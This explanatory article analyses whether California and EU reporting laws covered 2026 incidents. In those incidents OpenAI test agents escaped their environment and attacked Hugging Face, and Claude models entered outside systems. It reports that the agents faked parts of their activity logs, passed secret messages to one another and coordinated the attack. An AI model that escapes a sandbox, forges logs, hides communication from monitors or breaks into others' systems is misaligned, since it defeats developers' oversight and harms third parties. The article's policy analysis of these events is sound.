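In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

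The 2026 incidents were the first serious tests of the reporting rules in California and the EU. Nearly everything the public knows about the attacks came from the companies, from researchers the companies had given access, and from journalists.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of event, and the RAISE Act uses the same four.

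| Critical safety incident | Does the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
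| A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

The attack does not fit the second kind. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but this one fell far short of the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

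The only reason the third kind of incident doesn't apply is that it requires an injury. OpenAI's agents reached the open internet and attacked another company against OpenAI's wishes, which most people would call a loss of control. According to the California State Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm. A developer can therefore lose control of a model without having to tell the state, if nobody is hurt and the fourth kind doesn't apply.

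The fourth kind has several elements:

- **Deceiving the developer.** METR, which investigated the attack, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and left each other secret messages, as Mission Local reports. Faking a log deceives whoever relies on it.
- **Subverting controls or monitoring.** OpenAI could say that the agents only wanted to cheat in their test. That isn't a strong answer, because a model can subvert monitoring as a means to some other end.
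- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.** The agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. "This behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer, which the test was not designed to elicit. Cal OES could reply that a hacking test invites deception, especially since OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails for it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).
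- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest element to judge. Hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered, and more capable agents might do the same to a power company. On the other hand, these agents had a narrow goal, and the attack may show more about a weak test environment than about a danger to 50 people.

SB 53's reporting rules exempt an incident during an evaluation only if it is the fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, and the evaluation was designed to produce that deception. Mission Local overstates this exemption by describing the rules as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

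Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR's findings about the faked logs came out later that month, so Snow may have reached his view without the best evidence that the attack was the fourth kind of reportable incident. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but neither statement shows which requirement for reporting the attack failed to meet.

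Pho concluded in Mission Local that SB 53 did not cover the attack. This accurately describes the state's position but is less certain as a matter of law. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who alone can sue for penalties under the act, has announced an investigation into the attack and could disagree with Cal OES.

The case for reporting Anthropic's three incidents is weaker. According to Hardwareluxx, a configuration error had left a connection to the internet open, and the models got in through weak passwords or access points that required no login. Without evidence that the models deceived Anthropic, none of the four kinds of reportable incident seems to fit.

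### Whether EU law required a report

Besides injury, the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An attack on a company's servers is more likely to meet this definition than California's.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required a report on the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed a report, though the Act may not have required it.

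The main difficulty is that the EU AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute for this reason whether the Act covers the current cases. Experts cited by Hardwareluxx think it does not apply to these cases, but a Commission official says it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

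The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exception gives the Commission little help. The Act defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose in order to gather data, which does not fit an escape well. The Commission can better argue that if the exclusion covered everything that began as a test, a developer could avoid reporting an attack on a hospital because the attacking model was not yet for sale.

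A Commission spokesperson confirmed to the news outlet Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report about a related incident involving RubyGems, a platform for sharing software packages. The spokesperson said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, although the article's headline suggests that OpenAI broke the rules.

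### Who told the public, and when

LaPresse's *Usa, OpenAI denuncia incidente “senza precedenti”* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the victim, announced in mid-July that it had detected an intrusion, and that OpenAI disclosed about a week later that its own models were responsible. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents on 30 July.

The next day, European Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them privately before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials added no details about the attacks. At the August hearing, Cal OES discussed its own rules and also did not describe what had happened.

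People learned far more in late August from reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation. About 1,200 agents had found a message board and used it to communicate, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI set limits on that investigation. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised their work but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

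Journalists found some of what the companies had left out. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. Members of Congress had little success getting key records from OpenAI, so Bonta's investigation may be the best chance of learning what the company knew before July. His office may keep its evidence confidential too, at least until the office goes to court.

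### The Commission's first requests for information

In late August, the European Commission used its new power to request information. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August, which fits the interview. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because the interview had already been published by then.

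Virkkunen would not name the recipients. She said they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, but not all, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some companies for months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they were recipients.

She was more open about the questions on safety, which covered:

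- how companies protect their models, both physically and against hackers, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission sent its requests about copyright and training data separately. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, adds that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

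These were formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine a company for not answering. The Commission can also request information by formal decision, which puts more pressure on the company.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients. Virkkunen's remark about close contact might suggest that they weren't, since both had been briefing the Commission about the attacks. In September, however, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that several companies had received formal requests after the incidents, and that the Commission would not give details about particular models. By October, the Commission had found the two companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and asked both for more, according to a Euronews report summarised by Hardwareluxx. Those requests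 cover subjects so similar to the August ones that Euronews may have been describing the same letters.

The public has seen none of the answers. The AI Office was still studying them in November. It had learned of some incidents from the press, so it may have known little more about those than the press had reported.

The Commission also plans to rely less on companies' answers and, according to etailment, is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. Article 78 will protect those test results too, so the public will learn about them only if the Commission chooses to publish a version without the sensitive details.

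### What is secret by law and what nobody had to file

| What the public has not seen | Reason |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's report to the AI Office on the Hugging Face attack | Article 78 restricts the Office, and OpenAI has no duty to publish the report |
| Companies' answers to the Commission | The same |
| Internal-use summaries that developers sent to Cal OES in 2026 | Exempt from the California Public Records Act |
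| A California incident report on the attack | Cal OES says the law did not require one |
| A formal EU report on the RubyGems incident | OpenAI did not file one |
| What OpenAI knew in May and how it responded | OpenAI kept these questions out of the METR and Redwood investigation |

The bottom half of this table matters more for understanding the attacks. If California had repealed SB 53's records exemption in June, a journalist who asked Cal OES for OpenAI's incident report in August would probably still have received nothing, because the state did not think OpenAI had to send one. Changing the definition of an incident would have made a bigger difference to officials, but it would not have helped the journalist unless the exemption also changed.

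Cal OES might hold a relevant internal-use summary. If OpenAI assessed before July whether its agents could escape from a test, and treated such tests as internal use, it should have summarised the assessment for Cal OES. Outsiders can't tell whether it did. A low risk rating would embarrass OpenAI, while a high one would raise awkward questions for Cal OES, which may have read the summary weeks before the attack.

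Companies could also have reported voluntarily. SB 53 encourages them to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models (see the section reproduced by Counsel Stack), but it does not encourage them to report near misses involving frontier models. This is odd, since a near miss with a frontier model is probably the more useful warning.

### Proposals to change SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack because the bill had several "pathways" to a report. He is probably right. SB 1047 would have required companies to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt, including cases in which a model acted on its own or important controls failed. People could still have disagreed about whether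 this attack demonstrably increased that risk.

Newsom's office did not accept that the veto was a mistake. A spokesperson pointed to SB 53, which she said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it called for California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security. The passages Engadget quotes would require companies to monitor for such incidents but don't mention a duty to report them to the state, without which California could still learn about the next attack from a company's blog.

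On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by mid-November. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires them to consider widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover loss of control, including the recent attacks. They must also consider placing independent verifiers inside large developers and having such verifiers check companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. CalMatters reported that the recommendations could be the basis for a special legislative session.

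The agencies' report, which appeared on 18 November, recommends wider incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and emergency powers to shut a model down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, so the four-part definition applies until legislators change it.

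A wider definition will be hard to write. California's expert working group warned that governments would struggle to define reportable events clearly and to find enough staff to monitor the reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). If "loss of control" covered every agent that opened a forbidden web page, a company that runs 140,000 tests might have to file hundreds of trivial reports, and an official could easily miss a serious one.

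OpenAI's wording about other organisations' security would make a fairly clear test for reporting, and would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably Anthropic's three incidents. But it would not cover a model that deceived its developer without leaving the developer's network, so legislators should keep the fourth kind of incident and add this test alongside it. They could also drop the requirement of death or injury from the third kind.

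### Whether confidentiality leads to better reports

Defenders of confidential reporting argue that companies will tell a regulator more, and sooner, if the public can't read the report. A company that has just discovered an attack doesn't yet know the cause, and its lawyers will want to remove anything uncertain from a public statement. A prompt public report might also describe a flaw that nobody has fixed.

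Some of the events of 2026 support them. OpenAI and Anthropic informed the European Commission before they informed the public and before the Commission had any power to fine them. If Hennis is right, OpenAI also filed a formal report that it wasn't required to file. No leak of a developer's file from Cal OES or the AI Office is publicly known, so companies so far have no obvious reason to distrust either agency with their secrets.

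This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so OpenAI could expect questions whatever it did. Both companies also published their own accounts soon after telling the Commission. OpenAI did not file a formal report about RubyGems, despite the same confidentiality. Confidentiality may have helped the Commission hear about some incidents early, but it did not produce complete accounts.

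Aviation offers better evidence. Since 1976, NASA has run a system through which American pilots and other aviation workers report safety problems in confidence, with some protection from penalties. It has received well over a million reports. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a database that anyone can search. Publishing AI reports without revealing who filed them would be harder, because there are few frontier developers.

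Critics of confidentiality worry that it protects officials from scrutiny as well as companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If a committee chair can't tell, members of the public probably can't either. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page on the law justifies mandatory reporting as a way to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, but the public will get only anonymous annual totals from these reports.

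The public can lose access to official safety findings even when no statute requires secrecy. The small centre in the federal Commerce Department that tests AI models stopped publishing its safety reports in 2026, and Congress began asking why in August, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. None of the three laws covers the centre, and its example doesn't show that Cal OES or the AI Office would behave the same way.

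The METR and Redwood investigation is stronger evidence for the critics. OpenAI heavily restricted the investigation, but the results were public, so Calvin and others could see what was missing and complain. If METR and Redwood had sent the same report to Cal OES in confidence, only officials could have noticed the gaps.

Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, recommend that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the network of organisations able to evaluate models. Their summary does not call for publishing the incident reports. Their "trust but verify" approach relies on public bodies to check companies' claims, which is hard for Cal OES because SB 53 gives it no express power to request the evidence behind a report.

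The two sides are partly arguing about different stages of an incident. Confidentiality is most useful in the first days, when facts are uncertain and flaws haven't been fixed, and less useful once the company has fixed the problem. California could keep the first report confidential and require the company to publish a fuller account within, say, 90 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. OpenAI published its own report on the Hugging Face attack in about six weeks.
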